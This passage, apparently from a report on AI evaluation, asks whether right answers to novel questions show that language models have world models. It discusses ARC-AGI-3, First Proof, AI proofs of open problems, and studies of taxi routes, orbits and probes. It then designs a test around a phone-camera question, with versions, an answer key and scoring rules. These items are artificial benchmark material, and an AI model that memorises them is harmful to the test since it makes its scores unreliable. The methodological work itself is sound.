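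Knowing the rules was not always enough to play efficiently. In another level, the version without planning tools had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves recorded up to that point. But the model worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version. A tester who looked only at the action count might have concluded that the model didn't understand the game.

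The public games are now a weak test of novelty, because they have been online since March and the foundation itself released software that wins all of them by replaying human moves. Memory of the solutions could explain part of both scores, but it probably doesn't explain Schema's advantage, since the same model would have had the same memories in Claude Code. The 99.2% comes from one model, unlike an earlier result in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. That result was also somewhat generous, because Zeng and colleagues reran the weaker games with a stronger model and kept the better score.

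### The model, or the model with its harness?

ARC Prize originally refused to count scores from special harnesses. Its technical report argues that a harness can contain a lot of human intelligence about how to play, and that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need such help with a new task. People solve the games without training, strategy advice or tools.

The report supports this with an experiment in which outside researchers built harnesses using only three of the public games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. Neither game was among the three used to build the harness. The foundation concludes that such gains don't carry over to unseen games, but the two results suggest that the harness can help with games it wasn't built on, though not reliably.

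For Schema, there is better evidence that it works beyond ARC-AGI-3. DiG-bench, from August 2026, is a set of text games whose players must discover hidden rules about strings of letters, numbers and symbols. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, GPT-6 Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema after 20,673 actions, compared with 23 in OpenAI's programming tool Codex. People supplied Schema's advice to write down a theory, test it and plan with it, but that advice is as general as advice on how to do science.

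Adding components to a system doesn't always help. ARC Prize reported that one of the early prize winners in the contest for offline programs got its best score with all its additions switched off. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an openly available model and a single graphics card. The system keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. Frieder attributes the result to the combined effect of many design and training choices.

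Newer models also need less of this help. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking them, much as Schema makes models do. The foundation's technical report had predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models.

A tester should use the same harness for every model when ranking them, as ARC Prize does for its Standard scores. To find out whether a system worked out a game or remembered it, the tester mainly needs to know whether any part of the system contained the solution. Saved reasoning and a tool for checking programs don't contain it, so the 99.9% score is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra, with an adequate memory, can work out games it has never seen. It would still be misleading to compare that score with another model's Standard score.

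Developers may still have trained their models on thousands of similar games, as the technical report warns. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months is consistent with such training, but also with the models having become better at learning. Results on DiG-bench make it less likely that practice with similar coloured-grid games alone explains the rise. GPT-6 Astra won 19 of DiG-bench's 21 public games at maximum effort with only the basic harness, although they look nothing like coloured grids. Practice with many kinds of game could still have helped on both benchmarks.

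### Ten questions from mathematicians' own research

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had to invent new problems, but mathematicians regularly come across new ones in their work and answer many before telling anyone. In February 2026, eleven researchers used ten such questions for First Proof. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less, which its author had not put online. The researchers published the questions with their own encrypted answers, and released the answers about a week later.

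Encrypting the answers kept anyone from reading them or training a model on them while the test was running. It also let anyone check afterwards that the researchers had written the answers in advance and so couldn't have adjusted them after seeing what the models produced.

Nobody officially scored this first batch. OpenAI thought at least five of its model's ten proofs were probably correct. It had first included a sixth, on problem 2, but withdrew that assessment after mathematicians examined the proof. Google DeepMind's *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) reported six solutions, based on the majority view of the experts consulted, who disagreed about one of them. The two systems solved different sets of problems, which together covered eight of the ten.

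OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising approach, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The harness question therefore applies here too, because the staff were part of the harness. Judging the proofs was difficult, since a wrong proof can be convincing, as OpenAI's was on problem 2. An expert who knows which company's system wrote a proof may also judge it more or less generously. In the second batch, in June 2026, referees assessed the proofs blind, which removes this bias.

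An unpublished question may already have been answered, because a mathematician may not know that someone in another field has proved an equivalent result under a different name. Questions that come up in research also tend to be close to published theorems, so a model may need to go only a small step beyond them. Still, a model can't copy a proof that was never written down, and a five-page argument has many places where a mistake could invalidate it.

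Failures on First Proof are also informative. Someone had already answered each question in a few pages, so a model can't have failed because the problem was impossible or far beyond current mathematics.

### Old questions with new answers

A famous open problem, by contrast, is an old question whose solution can't be in a model's training corpus, because nobody has found it. Mathematicians have written about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. The corpus contains reformulations of it, partial results, and accounts of why earlier attempts failed. This material can help the model, so the problem is a poor test of whether it can make sense of something unfamiliar.

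Testing a model with an open problem only works if the problem really is open, which isn't always so. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, explained that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had retrieved existing solutions from the literature, which was useful, but it hadn't solved the problems itself.

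The same explanation is implausible for problems that whole fields have worked on for decades. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s about networks. According to Faisal, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. Because Alpöge and Claude worked together, that proof doesn't by itself show what Claude could have done alone.

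OpenAI's results of October 2026 involved less human help. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reported that the company had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, added that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Its failure on the other 91% is only weak evidence against its ability, because no person had solved those problems either.

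OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which shows how one wrong step can spoil a long argument. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The check confirms every step of these proofs, however the model found it, so nobody has to rely on a referee's impression.

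In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found in early December that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four.

djbinder found no sign that AI mostly finds counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. One might suspect a larger share for AI because a conjecture about all numbers is false if it fails for a single one, and a program can sometimes find that number by trying many candidates, without a long argument.

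First Proof and the open problems complement each other. A First Proof question has no literature of its own, so a model has to start by working out what kind of problem it is. Solving one is therefore better evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar question. Solving an open problem is better evidence that a model can find something people missed, because experts have already tried the obvious ways of using the large literature on it.

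### New combinations of known methods

Stored answers could explain these successes only if the semi-private games leaked or the literature contained an unnoticed equivalent proof. Neither is likely to explain results on this scale. But a model may have solved the problems by combining methods learned from other people's proofs and games.

Combining known methods is itself difficult, though. Suppose each step of a 50-step proof uses one of 1,000 known results. That gives 1,000⁵⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences, and almost all of them fail to prove the theorem. A model that finds a proof must have some way of telling which steps are promising. It may have learned this from thousands of other proofs, as a mathematics student does. Such a sense of what tends to work lies somewhere in the middle between word patterns and a world model.

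Mathematicians also work largely with known methods, so a sceptic who calls this mere recombination would have to say the same of most published proofs. A few proofs introduce an idea that creates a new field, but a count of solved problems doesn't show how many recent proofs do this. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones.

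Success on hard problems is also a poor guide to performance on easier ones. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a conjecture that had been open for about 50 years, but it scored 7.8% on games that members of the public could finish in minutes. OpenAI's two settings narrowed this gap, but the model still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. A person with the same mathematical record would almost certainly have done better at the games. Testers therefore have to ask a language model easy questions that nobody would think to ask that person, such as whether to walk to a car wash.

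## Does a right answer to a new question show a world model inside?

A right answer to a new question does not by itself show that a language model has a world model, because a machine could in principle answer every new question correctly without working anything out. The answer shows how the model behaves, and concluding that a world model is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour takes a further argument.

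### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine. Its programmers write down every hour-long typed conversation in which one party replies sensibly. The list is finite because people can only type so much in an hour. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each later sentence from the person, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

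The machine would reply sensibly even to a question nobody had ever asked, because the programmers would have prepared a reply in advance. Block thought the machine would have the intelligence of a toaster and its replies would only show how clever the programmers were. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His argument excludes only certain mechanisms, such as the list. He would have called Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

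Block also considered the objection that the list is impossibly long. He assumed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

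### What the size of the table settles

Levesque thought the size of the table mattered a great deal. His *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) contains an earlier version of his argument that no table could hold the sums of every list of twenty ten-digit numbers. A partial table would hardly help, because one with room for 10²⁰ of the 10²⁰⁰ sums would include a randomly chosen list with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

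Levesque argues that someone who instead memorized short instructions for adding would know how to add, even if they had never heard of addition. He would say the same of more unusual methods, as long as they take the numbers apart, use no outside help and extend to any list. He concludes that nobody could produce these sums reliably without adding, and that faking an unrestricted conversation must be even harder.

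Block and Levesque can both be right. Good behaviour doesn't logically guarantee that a machine works anything out, but no real machine can behave well in a long, unrestricted conversation by looking up whole replies. Testers deal with real machines, so they can ignore Block's lookup table.

Short tests are easier to fake with stored answers. Levesque accepts that a device could store the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and that someone who looked up a sum this way would not be adding. Faking an answer to a question with two possible answers, such as whether to walk or drive, is far easier than storing all those sums. People also keep asking about the same subjects, so a partial table of answers could do well on ordinary questions, which is a good reason to ask unusual ones.

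The size of the table also doesn't rule out a large collection of rules of thumb, which might be enough for a language model that is impressive but makes mistakes.

### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), found something like this in models that gave directions in Manhattan. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides. Each route was written as a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions. The models never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections and the 9,846 stretches of street between them.

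One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random routes. When asked for routes between pairs of points that were not in the training data, the models gave legal routes between 96% and 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time, which it could not have done by looking the routes up.

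Checking that each turn is legal doesn't show that a program has a map, because a program can pass this test without storing where anything is. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

Their own test looks further ahead. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there, however the driver arrived. Let C(*s*) be the set of continuations that a model treats as possible after route *s*, meaning that it gives every turn a probability above 1%. For two routes with the same destination, a model with a correct map should satisfy two conditions:

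- If the routes end at the same intersection, C(*s*₁) = C(*s*₂).
- If they end at different intersections, C(*s*₁) and C(*s*₂) should differ wherever the real streets do.

The researchers also tested the models with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the model continue from there. The table gives percentages.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same place, same continuations | Legal routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
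|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 100 | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 100 | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

The first two models could find routes to a destination but could not recover from a few wrong turns, whereas someone with a map easily could. They were trained only on efficient routes, so a detour often took them into situations unlike any in their training data, where a map would have helped.

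Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their software added false streets only when a route couldn't be drawn with real ones. The best-known map has streets that run in impossible directions and cross over other streets. Occasional random errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

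But that map came from the model trained on random routes, which handled detours well. When three-quarters of its turns were replaced, its routes were still legal 74% of the time. So a model can have a badly distorted map, by this measure, and still produce mostly legal routes. The measure is also strict. A pair of routes fails on a single difference, and a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as one.

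The researchers found a similar gap when they gave large language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed everyone's seat. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it accepted the same further statements only 21% of the time.

### One orbit, two world models

A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested for world models by teaching a model a new task from a few examples. Any program that learns this way has to guess about cases the examples don't cover, and its tendency to make some guesses rather than others is its inductive bias. If it has a model of the situation, its guesses should fit that model.

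The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it some examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the rest. By Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*².

The model's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. A simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same examples, so the examples contained enough information.

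*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as distant ones. Training only partly corrected this, so the model lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate a force.

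Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions the models could use. They then tried to read physical quantities from the models' internal numbers, scoring a perfect match as 1. With 100 past positions, they could read the shape of the planet's ellipse (0.998) more accurately than the force on the planet (about 0.9). With only two, the force scored higher than the shape, at about 0.999.

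The second result makes sense mathematically. If a planet's last two positions are *r*ₜ₋₁ and *r*ₜ, its next position after a short time Δt is approximately

*r*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(Δt)²,

where *a* is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model with only two positions can't fit a whole ellipse and needs something equivalent to *a*. The models with more positions predicted orbits more accurately, although their internal numbers matched the force less well.

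At least two world models can predict an ordinary orbit. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described the shape of the path, and Newton explained it with a force. A right prediction therefore doesn't show which one a model has. Telling them apart would take a question on which they give different answers, such as where the planet would go if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. Continuing the old ellipse would give the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model that has learned the forces can handle cases far outside its training data, but they did not test this.

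### Defining a concept and misapplying it

People often treat a good definition as a sign of understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works when testing people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If a language model can misunderstand haiku in ways no person would, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it understands them. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding a potemkin, after the fake villages.

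Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models did so correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example, and gave the wrong answer about 27.5% of the time when asked whether something was an example. The researchers doubled the second figure so that guessing would score 100%, and reported it as a "potemkin rate" of 55%.

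In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers say no person would give this combination of answers. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply. It also criticizes the doubled figures and the lack of a comparison with people. These criticisms are fair, but the reply halves all three rates when only the one for recognizing examples had been doubled. Its writer still thinks the results are some evidence that models generalize badly, and doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time.

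The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Mancoridis and colleagues also required models to classify several examples correctly before counting a concept as understood. This only slightly improved the chance that a model would get ten more right. Ten in a row is demanding, since a model that is right 90% of the time would manage it in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of cases. Still, the more lasting point is that a model that applies a concept correctly once, even to a new case, may still get the next case wrong.

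### Pattern matching as an ingredient of intelligence

All these studies contrast a coherent model of the world with something lesser. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), the psychologist Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, who works on AI at Google, reject this contrast. They argue that pattern matching is a key ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it.

Their evidence is that language models can translate nonsense. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a text with invented ones, but kept the word order, the numbers, small words such as "the" and endings such as "-ed". One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". No rule connects the invented words with the originals, so the model had to rely on the remaining structure.

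To rule out memory, the researchers also used texts that were only hours or days old. One was a sports report about an American footballer who "recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards". In the altered version, he "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs", and Gemini 2.5 Pro restored the receptions and the yards. Another was a question about whether people in the Netherlands eat a certain kind of bacon raw. From the altered version, OpenAI's o3 worked out that someone was asking whether a food was safe to eat. When the researchers put "Netherlands" back into the text, o3's translation was very close to the original but had beef instead of pork.

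Getting from two numbers and some grammar to American football takes much more than repeating phrases. A model has to combine what it has learned about language with what it has learned about sport. But the translations also show a weakness. In the original sports report, one good season "doesn't mean we ought to forget" seven years of mediocrity. Gemini translated the seven years of mediocrity as "seasons of steady growth". Nothing in the altered text reveals the word "mediocrity", but the sentence begins by praising the player and continues with "but", so a reader following the argument would expect something bad. The model supplied a phrase that is common in sports reports but doesn't fit the argument.

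Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas chose these examples as illustrations and had not yet published full results, so the examples don't show how often models succeed. They also aren't diverging questions, because the most typical text is usually the best guess about what the nonsense means.

### What is left of the test?

If pattern matching can include so much, asking whether a model uses patterns or a world model may seem pointless. "An object has to be where someone is going to clean it" is also a pattern. A model that learned this from thousands of texts about cars, dogs and carpets and applied it to a new case would be using knowledge about the world.

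A diverging question can still rule out particular patterns. A model that answers "drive" has not followed "short distance, so walk", and if it switches to "walk" for the gift card, it has not followed "car wash, so drive" either. It may be following a deeper pattern or using a world model, and the deeper the pattern, the less the two differ.

This makes the test more modest but clearer, since it shows which facts an answer depends on. The two conditions for the taxi routes also apply to ordinary questions. An answer should stay the same when the wording changes but the situation doesn't, as when chameleons become football fans, and it should change when the relevant fact changes, as when washing the car becomes buying a gift card. A model that meets both conditions across many situations behaves as if it had a world model of them. By Levesque's reasoning about addition, at some point no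 other mechanism is plausible. Nobody knows where that point lies for everyday situations, but a single right answer is certainly not enough.

### Looking inside

Researchers can also look for the world model directly, usually with a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact about the situation from a model's internal numbers. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used a probe on a transformer they had trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. Although the training data contained only the names of squares, the probe could predict which squares held which discs.

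A probe may find a fact that the model doesn't use. In the taxi study, a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time, even in the models that failed after a few detours. To test whether their model used what a probe found, Li and colleagues changed the internal numbers to represent a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it. This is better evidence than a right answer alone because it shows that the representation affects what the model does.

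A probe can also miss a representation if its labels use the wrong terms. Vafa and colleagues point out that probes of Othello models give different results depending on whether researchers label discs by colour or by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

Their own experiments suggest that these models represent only part of the board. When they trained Othello models to report the whole board, the reports often contained mistakes but still implied the right set of legal moves. A model that has learned only to predict moves may track just enough of the board to identify the legal ones. The training data also mattered in the 2024 study. A model trained on random games passed the test of whether the same positions get the same continuations, while one trained on championship games mostly failed it, although the two had scored similarly on older tests.

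For large language models, the evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who could read a map of the world from a model's internal numbers for place names. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". But Vafa and colleagues cite two studies, one of Othello and one of arithmetic, in which models seemed to rely on what the researchers call "bags of heuristics".

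In a similar experiment with the car-wash question, researchers would look for the model's internal representation of where the car is. If changing that representation made the model switch between "drive" and "walk", that would be direct evidence that the answer depended on the car's location. Outsiders can't do this with the strongest models, because only the developers have access to the models' internal numbers.

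### Judging the process as well as the answer

Most testers can at least read the reasoning that a model writes down. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should judge this reasoning along with the answer. It defines reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on what the earlier steps found. Scores for final answers can't show whether such a search took place. A model that has seen three school arithmetic problems may have to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to continue a familiar pattern, and the answer will look the same.

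Written steps matter because a transformer performs a fixed number of internal operations to produce each token, so it can't keep computing until it has solved a harder problem. Writing down intermediate results lets it perform more operations before it answers. This is consistent with GPT-4o's failures with made-up logical operators when it answered in only a few tokens.

Nwadike and colleagues want testers to check written reasoning for validity and faithfulness. Reasoning is valid if each step follows from the ones before, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Checking validity would have exposed the faulty reasoning of Perplexity's Sonar, which once recommended driving to the car wash because of the energy in a walker's food. Testers would also have credited Claude Sonnet 4 for the 31 chains of operators that it worked out correctly before stating the opposite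 answer.

Faithfulness is harder to check. Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, which is a valid method but not a faithful account of what it had done. Written reasoning is more reliable evidence when the answer demonstrably depends on it. In Schema, for example, models write the rules of a game as a program, and the harness runs that program to choose a plan.

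### Absent or unused?

A model that answers wrongly may still have a suitable world model that it didn't use. Block makes a similar distinction between a capacity and a disposition. A paralysed person may have the capacity to act intelligently but no disposition to do so, because acting also requires working muscles. Whether a language model uses what it has learned may likewise depend on the wording of the question, the room it has to reason and the format of the answer.

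Models sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. Examples include GPT-4o's poem, Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice to walk to the car wash, and cases where models agreed to impossible requests despite having the relevant knowledge.

In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the sun's pull at ten of them, then asked for the strength at the rest. The prompt called these strengths only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. The models had certainly learned Newton's law from their training data, so the failure doesn't show that they lacked it. They may have failed to connect it to the task, or may have had trouble with the arithmetic.

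A tester can separate these possibilities by adding one hint at a time, first saying that the numbers are forces and then, in another trial, supplying the formula as well. If the model succeeds with the label alone, it already had the law and failed to connect it with the problem. If it needs the formula, it may not have been able to recall the law. If it fails even with the formula, the difficulty is probably in the calculation.

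Hints have to be small, though, because a large one can supply the constraint the model missed instead of prompting the model to use it. The hint "How will the car get washed?" almost gives the answer away, so a model that corrects itself afterward may still be unable to find the constraint on its own.

Showing that a model had the right world model but didn't use it takes evidence beyond the wrong answer. For example, the model might succeed on the same situation in another format, or a probe might find the relevant fact while the model is answering wrongly. Without such evidence, a model most likely has no usable world model of a situation if it keeps failing in different formats, even with room to reason and the relevant facts provided.

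## How should such a test be written and run?

Most of the work in such a test comes before anyone asks a model anything. An example makes the steps easier to follow, and this one is the report's own:

"I want to send my insurer a sharp photo of the crack in my phone's screen. Should I use my phone's back camera, or borrow my sister's old phone, whose camera is worse?"

The right answer is to borrow the old phone, because a phone's back camera points away from its own screen. The camera's direction is the hidden constraint, and picture quality is the cue. Changing "my phone's screen" to "my tablet's screen" reverses the answer, because the phone's back camera can then photograph the crack.

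### Predicting the answers

The tester first writes down the pattern answer. Someone who wants a sharp photo and has two cameras nearly always uses the better one, so the tester predicts "the back camera" for both versions. Only the phone version is a diverging question. A model that gets the tablet version wrong is probably following some other habit, such as treating the question as a trick.

The tester should also look for shortcuts that give the right answer to both versions. This pair has at least two. One arises because the better camera is on a damaged phone in the phone version but not in the tablet version. A model could recommend borrowing because cracked phones tend to malfunction, without considering what the camera can see. Adding "Both cameras work" to both versions makes this less likely.

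The other shortcut uses only the wording: a model could avoid whichever phone the question mentions together with the crack. A third version, about a crack in "my phone's charger", detects this because the phone's camera can photograph the charger, so the model has no reason to avoid that phone.

| What is cracked | Right answer | A model that takes the better camera | A model that avoids the phone mentioned with the crack |
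|---|---|---|---|
| My phone's screen | Sister's phone | Wrong | Right |
| My tablet's screen | Back camera | Right | Right |
| My phone's charger | Back camera | Right | Wrong |

### Mirrors and screenshots

A mirror doesn't help the back camera. If the screen faces the mirror, the back camera faces the other way. But the front camera is on the same side as the screen, so it can photograph the crack in a mirror. If the question said only "my phone's camera", both options could work, which is why it specifies the back one. (Two mirrors would let the back camera see the screen, but few people would set them up to avoid borrowing a phone.)

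It is better to leave the question unchanged and decide in advance how to score an answer that suggests a mirror. Adding "I don't have a mirror" would rule out that answer, but it would also hint that the phone has trouble seeing itself.

A screenshot isn't a real alternative. It saves the image that the phone is displaying, and the crack is in the glass.

### Trying the question on people

People should answer the questions before models do. Each person should see only one version, since seeing two reveals what the test is for. They should also be able to answer "either" or "it depends".

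Requiring four out of five people to agree, as was done for CORE-100, will remove a badly broken question but not always a mediocre one. If 30% of people would choose the wrong camera, a group of five still has a 53% chance of including at least four who choose the right one. With 20 people and the same 80% threshold, the chance falls to 24%.

Li and colleagues published their reasons for rejecting candidate questions. One question depended on household bleach being unsuitable for a swimming pool, but people can use it to chlorinate one. Another depended on jewellery shops not replacing watch batteries, but many do. Neither hidden constraint was reliably true. The constraint in the phone question is geometric, so people are more likely to object to the two options than to the constraint itself.

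### Searching for earlier versions

Three web searches in December 2026 found no copy of the phone question. The closest matches were help pages from AKKO, a company that insures phones. To register a phone on its website, customers photograph the front in a mirror with the phone's own camera, then photograph the phone's "About" page with another phone or a laptop's webcam. AKKO's *How to correctly upload photos of your phone* also recommends using a mirror, from about six inches away. AKKO's *How to provide a photo of my device's ID* rules out a screenshot after a claim because the photo has to show any damage. A less similar page, Thirdfort's *My phone camera is broken*, advises people who can't complete an identity check with their own phone to use another device.

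These pages show why the question should specify the phone's back camera. If the wording were only "my phone's camera", the tester would mark a model wrong for recommending the camera and a mirror, which is the same advice a real insurer gives.

The search results also limit the claim that the question is new. AKKO's instructions for the "About" page contain most of the solution, which is to photograph a phone's screen with another phone. The instructions don't involve choosing between a better camera and a worse one, so that conflict may be new, but the underlying problem isn't. Three web searches are also weak evidence about what a private training corpus contains. The tester can say only that they found no text with this conflict. That is enough for a diverging question, as long as texts that recommend the better camera are far more common than texts like AKKO's.

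Typing the whole question into a search engine gives it to a company that may also train language models, so searching for parts of the question is safer.

### Freezing the questions

Once the questions have passed these checks, the tester stops editing them and publishes a hash of the file, which is a short code that a program calculates from the text. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the text. When the tester later releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that they haven't changed. The encrypted answers in First Proof served a similar purpose. Someone who guesses the text of a short question could confirm the guess by calculating its hash, so the tester should add some random characters to the file before hashing it.

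A hash proves that the file existed by a certain date, but the tester could still have tried the questions on a model beforehand, or published the hashes of ten different sets and revealed only the most striking one.

The frozen file should also contain the predictions, the scoring rules, the list of models and the number of runs. A tester can still change the plan for a good reason. Li and colleagues had planned to require an average rating of 4 out of 5 for how natural each scenario sounded, but no scenario that met their other conditions scored that high. They lowered the minimum to 3, based only on the ratings, and recorded the change.

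### Scoring the answers

For the phone version, the rules could be:

- Borrowing the sister's phone respects the constraint.
- Using the front camera with a mirror also respects it, though it is neither of the options. The tester reports separately how often this happens.
- Using the back camera ignores the constraint, even if the model adds a mirror.
- Taking a screenshot ignores it as well.

For the tablet and charger versions, only the back camera is right.

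The model should give its choice on the last line, after any reasoning, so that a simple program can read it. In CORE-100, at least 99.3% of each model's answers followed the required format. The tester should also swap the order of the two options in half the runs, in case a model favours whichever comes first.

The answer key can mislead the person or model grading the answers. A grader who reads "the camera can't see its own phone's screen" may apply this to the tablet as well. This is why GPT-5.4 rejected nearly every correct answer to the CORE-100 questions without a constraint. Li and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their larger benchmark, where a model that knew the intended constraint graded the answers. Two people regraded 300 of those answers. They agreed with the model 87% and 75% of the time on questions without the constraint, and at least 89% of the time on the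 other kinds. A grader should therefore see only the version of the question that the tested model answered and the right answer to that version.

### Asking in fresh sessions

Each run should start in a new conversation, without saved memories or web search. Otherwise the model may see its earlier answers or find a discussion of the question. The tester should record the exact model, the date and the reasoning setting.

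If a model is right in all of *n* independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For a single run, this is 95%. For ten runs it is 26%, and for 100 runs it is 3%. A single right answer therefore excludes only models that are almost always wrong.

Repeated runs cover only one question, so the tester also needs other situations in which a tool can't be used on itself. For example, someone might want to know exactly how much their kitchen scales weigh, and ask whether to use those scales or the less precise ones in the bathroom. Changing "scales" to "kettle" in the first part of the question makes the kitchen scales the right choice.

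### Letting a model write the questions

Writing dozens of such families is slow, so testers often have a language model draft them. These drafts can be subtly ambiguous. *ChatGPT creates a tricky simple puzzle by chance* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a puzzle that ChatGPT wrote and then repeatedly failed to solve. A family has two parents and two children, one child is the sister of the other, and the question is how many daughters there are. The other child could be a boy or a girl, so the answer is one or two. If the answer key listed only "one", a model that pointed out the ambiguity would be marked down.

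If a language model writes the test questions, they are likely to resemble existing ones, because a model tends to write what is probable given its training corpus. It may be especially bad at inventing questions with constraints that it would overlook itself. The company that runs the model also receives every draft.

Li and colleagues used Claude to draft the CORE-100 scenarios, but only people chose which scenarios to include and decided the right answers. The two Claude models tested came fourth and sixth out of ten, so the drafting gave them no obvious advantage, though ten models are too few to rule out a small one.

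### Humanity's First Exam

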